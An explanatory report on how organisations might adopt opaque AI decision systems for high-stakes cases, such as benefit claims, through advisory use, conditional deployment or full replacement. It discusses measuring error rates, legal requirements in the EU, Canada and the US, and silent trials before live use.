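# Advisory testing, conditional deployment or full replacement: choosing how to adopt AI for high-stakes decisions

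## The three pathways and how they differ

Courts, hospitals, welfare offices and companies use AI software in decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant on bail, which patient needs a specialist and who qualifies for a benefit. A decision system is AI software whose output is, or could become, a decision about a person or a case. Many are opaque, which means nobody can check the reasons for their outputs case by case, because the model is too complex, its owner keeps it secret, or both. The developer is the organisation that builds the system, and the adopter is the organisation that makes decisions with it.

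An adopter can use AI for high-stakes decisions in three ways. In advisory testing, the system makes recommendations, but nothing takes effect until a person has decided. In conditional deployment, the system's output takes effect without prior human approval, but only within stated limits on which cases it handles, how its decisions are reviewed or how long it operates. Under full replacement, the system decides every case of a given type, and people handle only appeals, audits and failures.

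The running example is entirely invented. An agency decides 50,000 disability-benefit claims a year. Its staff read each claimant's form and medical evidence, then grant or refuse the claim. An outside developer now offers the agency a system that reads the same file and returns either a grant or a refusal. The system is opaque, both because the developer treats the model as a trade secret and because even its own engineers could not trace how a file leads to an answer.

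### Who decides, when, and on which cases

If every caseworker at the invented agency stayed home one day, claims would pile up in advisory mode, because a recommendation has no effect until somebody acts on it. Under conditional deployment, the system would keep deciding the claims within its limits, and the others would wait. Under full replacement, decision letters would go out as usual. The most useful question to ask about a proposed system is who decides if nobody intervenes, and the answer has little to do with how capable the system is. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in the running of computer services, similarly grades systems by the strongest action each one takes without a new human decision. On that scale, a system that gathers evidence and recommends a diagnosis remains a copilot as long as a human chooses and carries out every action.

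The timing of human review also matters. A caseworker who spots a mistake before the decision takes effect can change the draft, but one who spots it two months later has to reverse a refusal, and the claimant has gone without the benefit in the meantime. Under conditional deployment, people mostly review decisions after they take effect, though the system may pass some cases to a person instead of deciding them (deferral).

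The pathways also differ in which cases the system covers. The best-known precedent is driving automation. SAE J3016, the engineering standard that sorts automated cars into levels, allows a level 4 car to drive itself without help, but only inside an "operational design domain" of geography, weather and road class that people have defined. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to software, giving the system total authority within the boundary and none outside it. A system's coverage is the share of cases it decides itself. Under full replacement, coverage is complete, but only for the kind of case in question. For example, an agency that hands over every change of address to a system has fully replaced its staff for that task only.

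| | If nobody intervenes | When a person sees the case | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The case waits for staff | Before the decision, without the system's output | Any the adopter chooses |
| Advisory mode | The case waits for staff | Before the decision, with the system's output | Any the adopter chooses |
| Conditional deployment | The system decides, within its limits | Mostly afterwards; beforehand if the system defers | Those inside the stated limits |
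| Full replacement | The system decides | Afterwards, on appeal, audit or failure | All cases of the kind |

The silent trial in the top row comes before all three pathways. The adopter runs the system on live cases but hides its output from the people making the decisions, so a bad recommendation can't hurt anyone. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that analyse satellite images during disasters, builds its sequence on the same idea. The agent must first pass benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It then reworks archived emergencies, and its results must match the delivered products within the service's normal quality tolerance. Before it gains more freedom, it must also agree with human analysts in "shadow mode", which is a silent trial. Conditional use comes late in the sequence, covers only low-consequence sub-tasks, and ends if there is any drift in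 the data or in the system's performance. To move on from each stage, the system must pass a gate, which is a test written down in advance. The proposal leaves the pass marks to the service that will use the agent. It also reports that no agent has formally passed even the first gate, because no benchmark publishes the figures that gate requires.

### Stakes, errors and opacity

Researchers developed machine learning largely for decisions in which a mistake does little harm, such as reading handwriting or choosing an advertisement. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts these with high-stakes decisions, where even a single error may be unacceptable. How hard an error is to undo matters as much as its size. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, separate actions that are easy to reverse, such as drafting a note that a caseworker can amend, from those that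 take a formal cancellation or an appeal to reverse. They treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, whoever authorises it. Refusing a disability claim is therefore high-stakes on both counts, even if a human signs the letter.

A false positive is a grant to someone who does not qualify, and a false negative is a refusal of someone who does. The error rate is the share of all decisions that are wrong, so it combines both kinds of error. At the invented agency's volume, each percentage point of overall error comes to 500 claims a year. If one system wrongly refuses nine claimants in a hundred and wrongly pays one, while another wrongly pays nine and wrongly refuses one, both have an error rate of 10 per cent, but few claimants would be indifferent between them. An adopter therefore needs a separate figure for each kind of error, such as the share of qualifying claimants whom the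 system refuses.

Opacity changes what can count as evidence that a decision is right. If a caseworker refuses a claim because the applicant can supposedly lift 20 kilograms, but the medical report puts the limit at 2, a supervisor can find the mistake by reading the file. The same check works on a simple written rule. An opaque system gives the supervisor no reasoning to compare with the file, which leaves only its track record of how often similar outputs were right in similar cases. A developer who can supply neither reasons nor measured performance gives the adopter no grounds for relying on the system. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) compares such a system to a measuring instrument, which no clinic would use before somebody had calibrated it against known references. Like a calibration, a track record holds only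 for the conditions in which it was measured, and an error rate doesn't show which decisions are wrong.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the standard argument against relying on developers to supply an explanation with each output. Such explanations usually come from a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the two models agree nine times in ten, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the reader cannot tell which. Even when their outputs match, the two models may use different factors. For example, if a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, its explanation could cite race, which the model never used, because age and criminal record both correlate with race in American data.

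Rudin would stop the agency well before this point. In her view, high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read, and the idea that such models are less accurate is mostly a myth when the data consist of meaningful, structured variables. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. It draws on more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well. Her argument is strong for structured data but weaker for scans and free text, and she grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. A disability file holds both tick-boxes and doctors' letters, so her argument does not settle the agency's choice. Still, before the agency pays for a system that nobody can inspect, it has good reason to have someone build the simple model and compare the two.

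### Where the labels mislead

A pathway's name describes the formal arrangement, which may differ from how decisions are actually made. Suppose the invented agency adopts the system in advisory mode and its caseworkers accept every recommendation. The agreement rate, the share of cases in which a reviewer accepts the system's output, is 100 per cent. The caseworkers might accept everything because the system is always right, because they are short of time, or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. The agreement rate is the same in each case. In practice the system is deciding 50,000 claims a year, even if the procedure manual calls it advisory, and the law has its own tests of who really decides.

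Reviewers can also lack the information they need to disagree sensibly. COMPAS is advisory and the judge makes the decision, but its score does not account for how serious the current crime is. Judges have to add that factor themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. A judge who does not know this cannot correct the score or decide how much to discount it.

The label "fully automatic" misleads in the opposite direction, because a system described that way may be able to do very little. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish autonomy, the extent to which an agent operates without its user's involvement, from agency, its capacity to act, which depends on its tools. Their example is an agent that runs calculations in the background all day without supervision, which has high autonomy but very little agency. Safin and Balta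 apply the distinction to public administration. One of their cases is a system that scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard without asking anyone. They consider it viable even under strict compliance rules because it cannot alter any official record.

The invented agency could likewise let the system act alone on only the most clear-cut claims, one in twenty, and only to grant them, while staff handled the rest as before. Each percentage point of error on those claims would mean 25 wrong decisions a year, all of them overpayments. In an advisory system that covered every claim, with reviewers who accepted every recommendation, each percentage point would mean 500 wrong decisions, including some refusals of people who cannot work. Attentive reviewers would narrow that gap and might reverse it. The risk of each design depends on its scope, the kind of errors it makes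 and what reviewers actually do, so nobody can rank the two from their names alone.

### From levels of automation to levels of permission

Engineers have graded machines by their independence since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the later scales back to it. A single scale assigns one level to a whole system, but in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision, carrying it out) and let the level of automation vary for each. Under their model, the invented agency could almost fully automate the extraction of facts from medical letters and leave staff to choose between grant and refusal.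 The three researchers also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. A caseworker's job changes, for example, when she reads a recommendation before opening the file.

The ladder survived anyway, most visibly in the SAE driving levels, although Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The driving levels also distinguish who takes over when things go wrong, which matters for every later pathway. A level 4 car must reach a safe state with no human available, but *Defining AI-Native Systems* points out that it need not drive any better than a level 3 car.

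Recent proposals distinguish what a system can do from what it may do, which the ladder tends to merge. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a highly capable agent can still be required to consult its user before each action. Under *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, permission also depends on the setting. A robot that can safely work alone in a warehouse does not automatically have permission to work alone in a care home, though its abilities are the same in both.

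Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned this into a procedure at the oil company ExxonMobil. Assessors first rate a system's capability from 1 to 5, which caps the level of autonomy they can permit. They then choose the permitted level based on possible harm, reversibility and accountability. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the company does not deploy the system in that form. One of the two systems studied helps engineers who deal with about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. The assessors judged it capable of acting under supervision but kept it advisory, because wrongly sized equipment cannot be removed from a well. The other system repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this unsupervised, but a human approves the consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt downstream systems. The framework also permits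 the reverse arrangement, in which a weaker system has more freedom within a narrower scope. These two cases at one company show that the procedure is workable but not that it prevents harm, and Zheng and colleagues leave wider evaluation to future work.

If permission is separate from capability, there need to be rules for how a system earns more of it. Zabolotnii and colleagues propose "graduated authority" for clinical AI. The system begins by flagging discrepancies, moves on to recommendations that clinicians review, and may eventually take a limited direct part in clearly defined tasks. Their scale stops short of full replacement. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, set out four stages from assistance to "governed autonomy", and a system must demonstrate reliability before each step. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026)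 applies the idea to each skill separately. Promotion requires both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, while demotion happens automatically when quality drops. This asymmetry is sensible where a wrong promotion harms claimants and a wrong demotion mostly wastes staff time.

These schemes are designs, and there is little evidence for them. Zabolotnii and colleagues describe their measures of trust as a starting point for validation, and Cheng and colleagues illustrate their stages with a customer-service email agent that they do not present as a real deployment. Some schemes would also accept evidence that can mislead. *ARC* sensibly asks for more proof at higher levels of autonomy, but part of that proof is a low rate of human intervention. A low rate means that reviewers usually agree with the system, which can happen as easily because they are inattentive as because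 the system is accurate. If the invented agency relied on that figure alone to give its system more autonomy, it would do so fastest in the offices where staff had stopped checking. It would need a measure that does not depend on those reviewers, such as an audit sample, in which other staff independently re-decide randomly chosen claims to estimate the error rate.

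## What to establish first: the decision, the present error rate and the law

The hypothetical agency should use an audit sample to measure the error rate of the staff who now decide claims before it measures the system that might assist or replace them. A system that gets one claim in ten wrong would be an improvement in an office that gets one in five wrong, but would do harm in an office that gets one in fifty wrong. The agency also needs basic facts about the decision and advice from its lawyers, who may rule out a pathway before any testing begins.

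### The facts to collect

Most of these facts are easy to collect, and experienced caseworkers already know several of them. The baseline error rate, which is how often the present human process is wrong, is harder to find.

| Fact | At the invented agency | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from each kind of error | A wrong refusal leaves someone who cannot work without income; a wrong grant costs public money | Which errors the adopter must prevent first |
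| Whether staff can undo an error, and how fast | An appeal restores the money but not the months without it; recovering an overpayment is slow and can cause hardship | Whether checking decisions afterwards is good enough |
| Whether the right answer ever becomes known | Seldom, unless the claimant appeals | Whether the adopter can learn from outcomes or must pay for re-deciding |
| Volume | 50,000 claims a year, about 200 each working day | How fast errors pile up, and how fast evidence does |
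| Time for each case | The hours staff now spend on a file, and the wait that claimants can bear | Whether a reviewer could really read the file |
| Baseline error rate | 8 per cent, or 4,000 wrong decisions a year | The figure that the system has to beat |

How quickly an error can be corrected matters as much as whether it can be corrected at all. If staff can fix a wrong address in an afternoon, checking after the event works well enough. But if a court wrongly detains a defendant, they may lose their job over the weekend, and a later hearing won't restore it.

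Adopters can easily overlook whether they will ever learn if a decision was right. A hospital that misreads a scan will often find out because the patient gets worse, but a court that detains a defendant never learns whether he would have come back for trial. The agency's position is closer to the court's. A claimant it wrongly refuses may appeal, but may also give up or move in with relatives, and the agency hears only about the appeal.

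At 200 claims a day, the agency can gather a lot of evidence in a month, but a fault can also do a lot of harm in that time. Caseworkers tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas a fault in a single system recurs on every similar claim until somebody notices. If the fault affected one claim in twenty, the agency would make about 10 bad decisions a day and more than 200 in a month.

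Planners should closely examine how much time staff will spend on each case, because the savings from advisory mode usually come from cutting that time. If the agency's business case is based on staff spending a quarter of their present time on each file, the agency is also assuming that they will stop reading most of the file. It can't then count on them to catch the system's mistakes.

Canadian federal departments that automate decisions work from a longer list. They must complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Its preparation notes add the clients' needs and any barriers they face, the source of the input data, and the record that the system keeps of its own recommendations. Oddly, a department that does not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, which makes a project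 look safer when the question is about risk. An adopter elsewhere would do better to assume the worst about each unknown until the answer is found.

### Measuring how often staff are wrong now

To measure its baseline error rate, the invented agency draws a random sample of 1,000 claims from all those its staff granted or refused last year. A clerk restores each file to what the caseworker had on the day of the decision, then removes the decision and any notes that would reveal it. Two experienced assessors decide each claim without seeing each other's answers, and a third settles any disagreements. The agency counts the original decision as wrong if the panel reaches the opposite one. The panel disagrees with 80 of the 1,000 decisions, which gives the 8 per cent in the table.

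That figure is an estimate, with a margin of about 1.7 percentage points either way. This is the usual 95 per cent margin, calculated as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) for an error rate p in a sample of n claims. The true number of wrong decisions is therefore probably between 3,200 and 4,800 a year. If the agency had re-decided only 100 claims and found 8 errors, the margin would have been more than 5 points, too wide for a useful comparison with any plausible system.

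The panel also makes mistakes, which can distort the result considerably when the error rate is low. Suppose staff are wrong on a share p of claims and the panel, independently, on a share r. The two will disagree on p(1 − r) + r(1 − p) of claims. A single assessor who errs on 3 per cent of claims would disagree with 8 per cent of staff decisions even if staff were wrong on only 5.3 per cent. Paying for two such assessors, and a third to break ties, would reduce the panel's error rate to about 0.3 per cent, and 8 per cent disagreement would then mean a true staff error rate of about 7.8 per cent.

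The calculation assumes that the assessors' mistakes are independent of the caseworkers' mistakes. This won't be quite true, since both groups trained in the same offices and tend to find the same files hard. When both make the same mistake, the panel agrees with the decision and the error isn't counted, so shared mistakes lower the estimate. The agency should also publish how often its two assessors disagreed with each other. If they disagreed on a fifth of the claims, some of the apparent errors come from vague rules, which software can't fix.

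Shortcuts give less reliable figures. Counting successful appeals misses nearly every wrong grant, because few people appeal a decision to pay them. It is also a poor guide to wrong refusals, because people who appeal differ from those who give up. Another shortcut is to accept the developer's accuracy figure, but this may come from comparing the system's outputs with the agency's own past decisions, which measures agreement with staff. If staff are wrong 8 per cent of the time, a system that decided every claim correctly would score 92 per cent, while one that copied every staff decision, including the mistakes, would score 100 per cent.

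The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires American federal agencies to support the expected benefit of a high-impact AI system with metrics or qualitative analysis, "as compared to existing agency processes". It does not prescribe a method, and because qualitative analysis is allowed, an agency could comply without measuring its own error rate.

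The invented agency should measure its present error rate before it adopts anything. Once caseworkers have seen recommendations for a year, nobody can measure how they would have decided without them. The agency also needs to keep the panel's procedure, because the comparison is fair only if it later tests the system in the same way on the same kind of file. It should also record how many of the 80 errors were wrong refusals, so that it has a baseline for each kind of error.

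### When European law treats advice as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone disability benefit clearly has such effects. If the invented agency were in the EU, the article would directly affect conditional deployment and full replacement, and it could also apply to a badly run advisory system.

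Advisory mode stays outside Article 22 only while people make a real contribution to the decision. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), repeats the European regulators' standard example, in which a system produces what is in effect a recommendation and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before deciding. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes the same regulators' warning that an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". EDPS (2025), guidance from the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, is stricter and defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions. To show that it meets this definition, an adopter would have to compare decisions made with and without the reviewers.

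The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the EU Court of Justice considered credit scores produced by the German company SCHUFA. The person who brought the case had been refused a loan and wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it (as quoted by the law firm Michalsons), even though the lender decides whether to grant the loan. It relied on the German court's finding that too low a score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (as explained by the legal blog Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court was also concerned that if only the lender's step counted as a decision, people would lose their right to information about the logic behind the score.

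The facts of that case differ from the invented agency's, because the agency would run the system itself and be responsible for both the recommendation and the decision. Still, if its caseworkers accepted almost every recommendation, a claimant's lawyer could argue that the system was deciding. The judgment set no threshold for the agreement rate, and that rate alone could not show whether the system was deciding. The agency would need other evidence that its staff exercise judgement, such as how long they spend on a file and what reasons they write down.

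Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. A benefits agency has no contract with its claimants, and consent from someone who needs the money to live on is seldom freely given, which leaves legislation. Disability files also contain health data, for which Article 22 is stricter and requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

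An EU agency without such a law should therefore assume that it cannot lawfully adopt full replacement. Conditional deployment is probably ruled out too, even if the system only grants claims, because a grant also has legal effects. PANELFIT, a set of guidelines for data research, quotes the regulators' advice that an organisation in this position should not proceed with the fully automated model, but may increase human involvement until the process is no longer fully automated.

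Even with a statute, a claimant could still ask how the system reached its answer. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people subject to an automated credit assessment must get an explanation that lets them understand and challenge it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union issued ruling in lawsuit*. The same reasoning would be a problem for the invented agency, because its developer could not supply such an explanation. The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so the agency's lawyers should work from the version in force on the day they advise.

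### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI, including assessing whether people qualify for public benefits. A system with a listed use is generally still covered when a human signs the decision, so advisory testing would bring most of the same duties as conditional deployment or full replacement.

Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the adopter to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell people when it makes or assists decisions about them. Under Article 27, public bodies and some other adopters must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system. According to the law firm DLA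 Piper, this assessment must describe the human oversight measures, internal governance and complaint arrangements.

Article 60 governs tests in real conditions before a system goes on the market. The developer runs the test, alone or with an adopter, under a plan that the national authority has approved. People in the test must normally give informed consent, and the tester must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. A test may last up to six months and be extended once, by up to six more. In six months, the invented agency could test the system on at most 25,000 claims, and in practice only on those whose claimants agreed.

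None of these articles bans a pathway outright. In the autumn of 2026 they were not yet the pressing problem, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July had postponed the high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The GDPR applies until then. Most of a five-year contract signed in 2026 would fall under the new duties, so it makes sense to write them into the contract.

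### Canada's impact levels

Canada links the required human role to the seriousness of the decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal systems into four impact levels, from Level I, where the effects are usually reversible and brief, to Level IV, where they are irreversible and perpetual. The 2023 version allows a system to decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and the system needs approval from the department's deputy head at Level III or the Treasury Board at Level IV.

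Refusing a disability claim fits the description of Level III well, since its effects "can be difficult to reverse and are ongoing". On that reading, the 2023 text would allow the invented agency to use only advisory mode for refusals. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive still covers systems that only assist an officer. Systems in a test environment are exempt.

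Some of the directive's other requirements would help an agency buying an opaque system. A department that licenses proprietary software must keep the right to access and test it, and to let outsiders audit it. At the higher levels, the department must give a meaningful explanation to anyone it refuses a benefit. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* adds that experts must review every system above the lowest level.

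The questionnaire's score determines the level, sometimes with odd results. The risk questions carry up to 169 points, of which 55 are for questions about data and 52 for questions about impact, including reversibility. A hypothetical project with 90 points has 53 per cent of the maximum and falls in Level III, which starts at 51 per cent. If the department also earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, and the project drops to Level II. Under the 2023 rules, a human would no longer have to make the final decision, even though a wrong refusal would be just as hard to reverse. The mitigation may be real, but it includes consultations and privacy assessments, which do little for someone whose claim the system has misjudged.

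The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025. The government's *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The November 2024 draft, published in the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have required departments to test for accuracy, which the 2023 text did not mention, and to log every human override. According to the assessment tool's May 2026 page, human involvement still increases with the impact level. A department should check the current appendix to see how much human involvement each level now requires.

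### American agencies and courts

Memorandum M-25-21, which Vought signed in April 2025, applies to American federal agencies. Under it, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect, with or without human oversight. Deciding applications for critical federal benefits is presumed to be a high-impact use. If the invented agency were federal, it would have to assume that both an advisory system and a fully automated one were high-impact, unless an official explained in writing why the output was not a principal basis for the decision.

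An agency may choose any pathway, but each high-impact system must meet a set of minimum practices. Before using the system, the agency must test it under conditions that reflect real use. If the agency has no access to the model, it can query the system and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and receive the results. If the developer is secretive, the agency should prefer to query the system itself, since the vendor would otherwise be testing its own product. An official who took no part in the development reviews the impact assessment, and a named person signs to accept the risk. People affected must have access to a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. If a system does not meet the practices, the agency must stop using it, although the agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements for stated reasons.

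Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices on four conditions. The pilot must be of "limited scale and duration", the chief AI officer must certify it, people must be able to opt in and out where possible, and the agency must still follow the practices where practicable. The memorandum sets no numerical limit on either scale or duration, and it doesn't restrict the exemption to pilots in which the system only advises. An agency could therefore let a system decide several thousand real claims and call it a pilot, and the claimants would have weaker protection than if the system were permanent. A careful agency would write a maximum number of cases and an end date into the certificate. States can go further and suspend a rule for a trial, as Utah did with licensing rules for prescription renewals.

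In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved advisory use of an opaque system in criminal sentencing, where the stakes are higher than in decisions about benefits. Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting rearrest. He argued that he could not test the score's accuracy because the formula was secret. The court ruled against him, in part because he could check the answers that went into the score and because the judge was free to disregard it.

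Under the court's conditions, a judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. The report containing the score must also include warnings that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups and not the individual, that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority defendants. These warnings are serious, but they don't help the judge correct the score, because a judge who learns that a tool may be biased still doesn't know whether a particular defendant's score is too high, or by how much.

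### The objection that oversight rules protect bad systems

In most of these rules, the main safeguard is human involvement. It takes a decision outside Article 22, satisfies the Canadian directive at its higher levels and helped to make the COMPAS score acceptable in Wisconsin. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes human review as American policymakers' default answer now.

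Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials can overrule the system, and some require human input to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them rest on an untested assumption that people can spot and correct a system's mistakes, and concludes from the research that people mostly cannot. The evidence on advisory pilots bears on this conclusion.

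He then argues that these rules can do harm. An agency that wants to adopt a system with known faults can answer every criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The rule lends the system legitimacy without improving it, and when something goes wrong, the official takes the blame instead of the agency and the developer. *Loomis* fits this account well. The court listed several reasons to distrust the score but still let judges see it, trusting them to account for its defects.

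Green proposes a two-stage process that would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only with approval. The invented agency would therefore have to test its caseworkers together with the system before claiming that their oversight was a safeguard.

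The obvious drawback of public review is delay. The agency's staff make 4,000 wrong decisions a year, so if the system would have halved that number, a year of review would lead to 2,000 avoidable errors. If the system would have doubled it, a review that stopped the purchase would prevent 4,000 extra errors in each year of the contract. Whether Green's procedure is worthwhile depends on how often agencies are about to buy a system that would increase errors, and whether reviewers would recognise it. Public approval could become a formality too, though a panel that spends weeks on one question has a better chance of getting it right than a caseworker with a few minutes for each file.

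*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for a milder remedy, which is to keep the human reviewer and check continuously whether the review works. It warns that oversight without such checks could leave people worse off. M-25-21 avoids part of Green's criticism, because an agency cannot escape the high-impact label by adding a reviewer. But the independent reviewer it requires works for the same agency as the person who accepts the risk, and nobody outside the agency has to approve the system before it is used.

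## Testing on live cases without using the output

The invented agency now knows that its staff get about 8 per cent of claims wrong. A silent trial can measure how often the system would be wrong on the same kind of claim, at no risk to claimants. The developer will probably offer its own test results, but these come from old files, and a model that does well on old files can fail completely on new ones.

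### A model that failed on its first live cases

Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto built a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which have an obstruction that needs surgery. On images held back from the original data, its AUC was 0.90. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. From August to December 2020, they ran the model on 523 kidneys from new patients without showing its predictions to the patients' doctors (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022, *The silent trial*). The AUC fell to 0.50, and the model classed every kidney as obstructed, including the 387 that were not.

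The main cause of the low AUC was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the researchers re-saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. They had first suspected a change in the patients, because the new infants were younger, at 35 weeks on average against 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51.

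The researchers had already used the 523 kidneys to find the fault, so a good score on those kidneys proved little. They retrained the model on both sets of images and tested it on another 711 kidneys, where the AUC was 0.91. After any repair, the invented agency should likewise start a new trial on new claims.

The Toronto team found the fault in its model before any doctor relied on it. Hospitals had widely adopted the Epic sepsis model, which predicts the onset of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before its faults were found. Kwong and colleagues recount that an external validation, which tests a model on patients from outside its development data, found poor discrimination (the model was bad at ranking patients who developed sepsis above those who did not) and poor calibration (its stated risks did not match how often sepsis occurred).

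Clinical testing of AI devices is still patchy. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on a study of the 1,357 AI devices that the American regulator had authorised by December 2025. Only 2.5 per cent had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated three for clinical effectiveness. Silent trials have become common in research. In *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, Rokach (2026) classifies 1,802 of 8,532 registered medical AI trials as silent, although language models did most of the classification, using registry descriptions.

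There is no agreed way to run a silent trial. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a review led by the university's researchers found huge variation between silent trials, some of which reported figures of no clinical use. A group called CANAIRI is drafting guidance, but for now an adopter has to write its own protocol. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), a paper by members of the group, describes a major gap in evidence about how a product performs at the place that will use it.

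### Running the trial

The agency first has the developer freeze the system. The protocol records the version and every setting, and if the developer changes any of them, the count of cases starts again. Otherwise the results would cover a mixture of systems, and the one the agency eventually uses might not be among them. Researchers often neglect this step. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 131 studies of 36 commercial products that read eye images, and only 27 per cent of the studies reported which version of the model they had tested. Since the invented system is opaque, the agency can't inspect it for changes, but it can resubmit the same few hundred old files each week and check whether the answers change.

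Before the first claim arrives, the agency also writes down the highest acceptable rate for each kind of error, how many claims it will check, and what happens if the system fails the test. Anyone who sets the error limits after seeing the results will be tempted to choose limits the system already meets.

*How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes how Recidiviz, an American nonprofit that makes software for prisons and probation offices, grades errors by severity. A case note that wrongly states that someone uses drugs falls in the worst class, and a wrong timestamp in a milder one. Error rates in both classes must stay under limits that tighten at each stage, and a sustained rise in errors sends the tool back a stage. The article does not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are. Utah's agreements on AI prescription renewals also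 set conditions for moving to the next stage. The invented agency would need separate limits for wrong refusals and wrong grants.

The trial then covers every claim that arrives, in order. If staff or the developer could choose the claims, they would tend to leave out the messy files, and the system would look better than it is. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London followed this rule when it tested a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that, for six months in 2024, the model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions to the relevant services, and the researchers tallied the results month by month. At the agency, the system should read the file that the caseworker will decide on, but without her notes, because it could use them to copy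 her judgement. Files that the system fails to process also count as results.

Nobody involved in the decisions may see the output, including supervisors, who might otherwise send back the claims where it differed from the staff decision and so change the staff error rate during the trial. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British test of chest X-ray software in which the team hid the output from radiologists and other clinicians, reviewed it afterwards and used the findings in the safety documentation.

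The panel from the baseline study then decides a random sample of the claims again, without knowing the caseworker's or the system's answer. The agency should pay the panel itself because developers have an interest in the result. In the eye-imaging review, only 38 per cent of studies were independent of the manufacturer, and 22 per cent used human readers as their only standard of what was correct.

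The panel could save time by checking only the claims on which staff and the system disagree. A claim has only two possible outcomes, so exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. The panel could therefore find out which makes fewer mistakes, but not how many mistakes either makes, because it would not check the claims that both get wrong.

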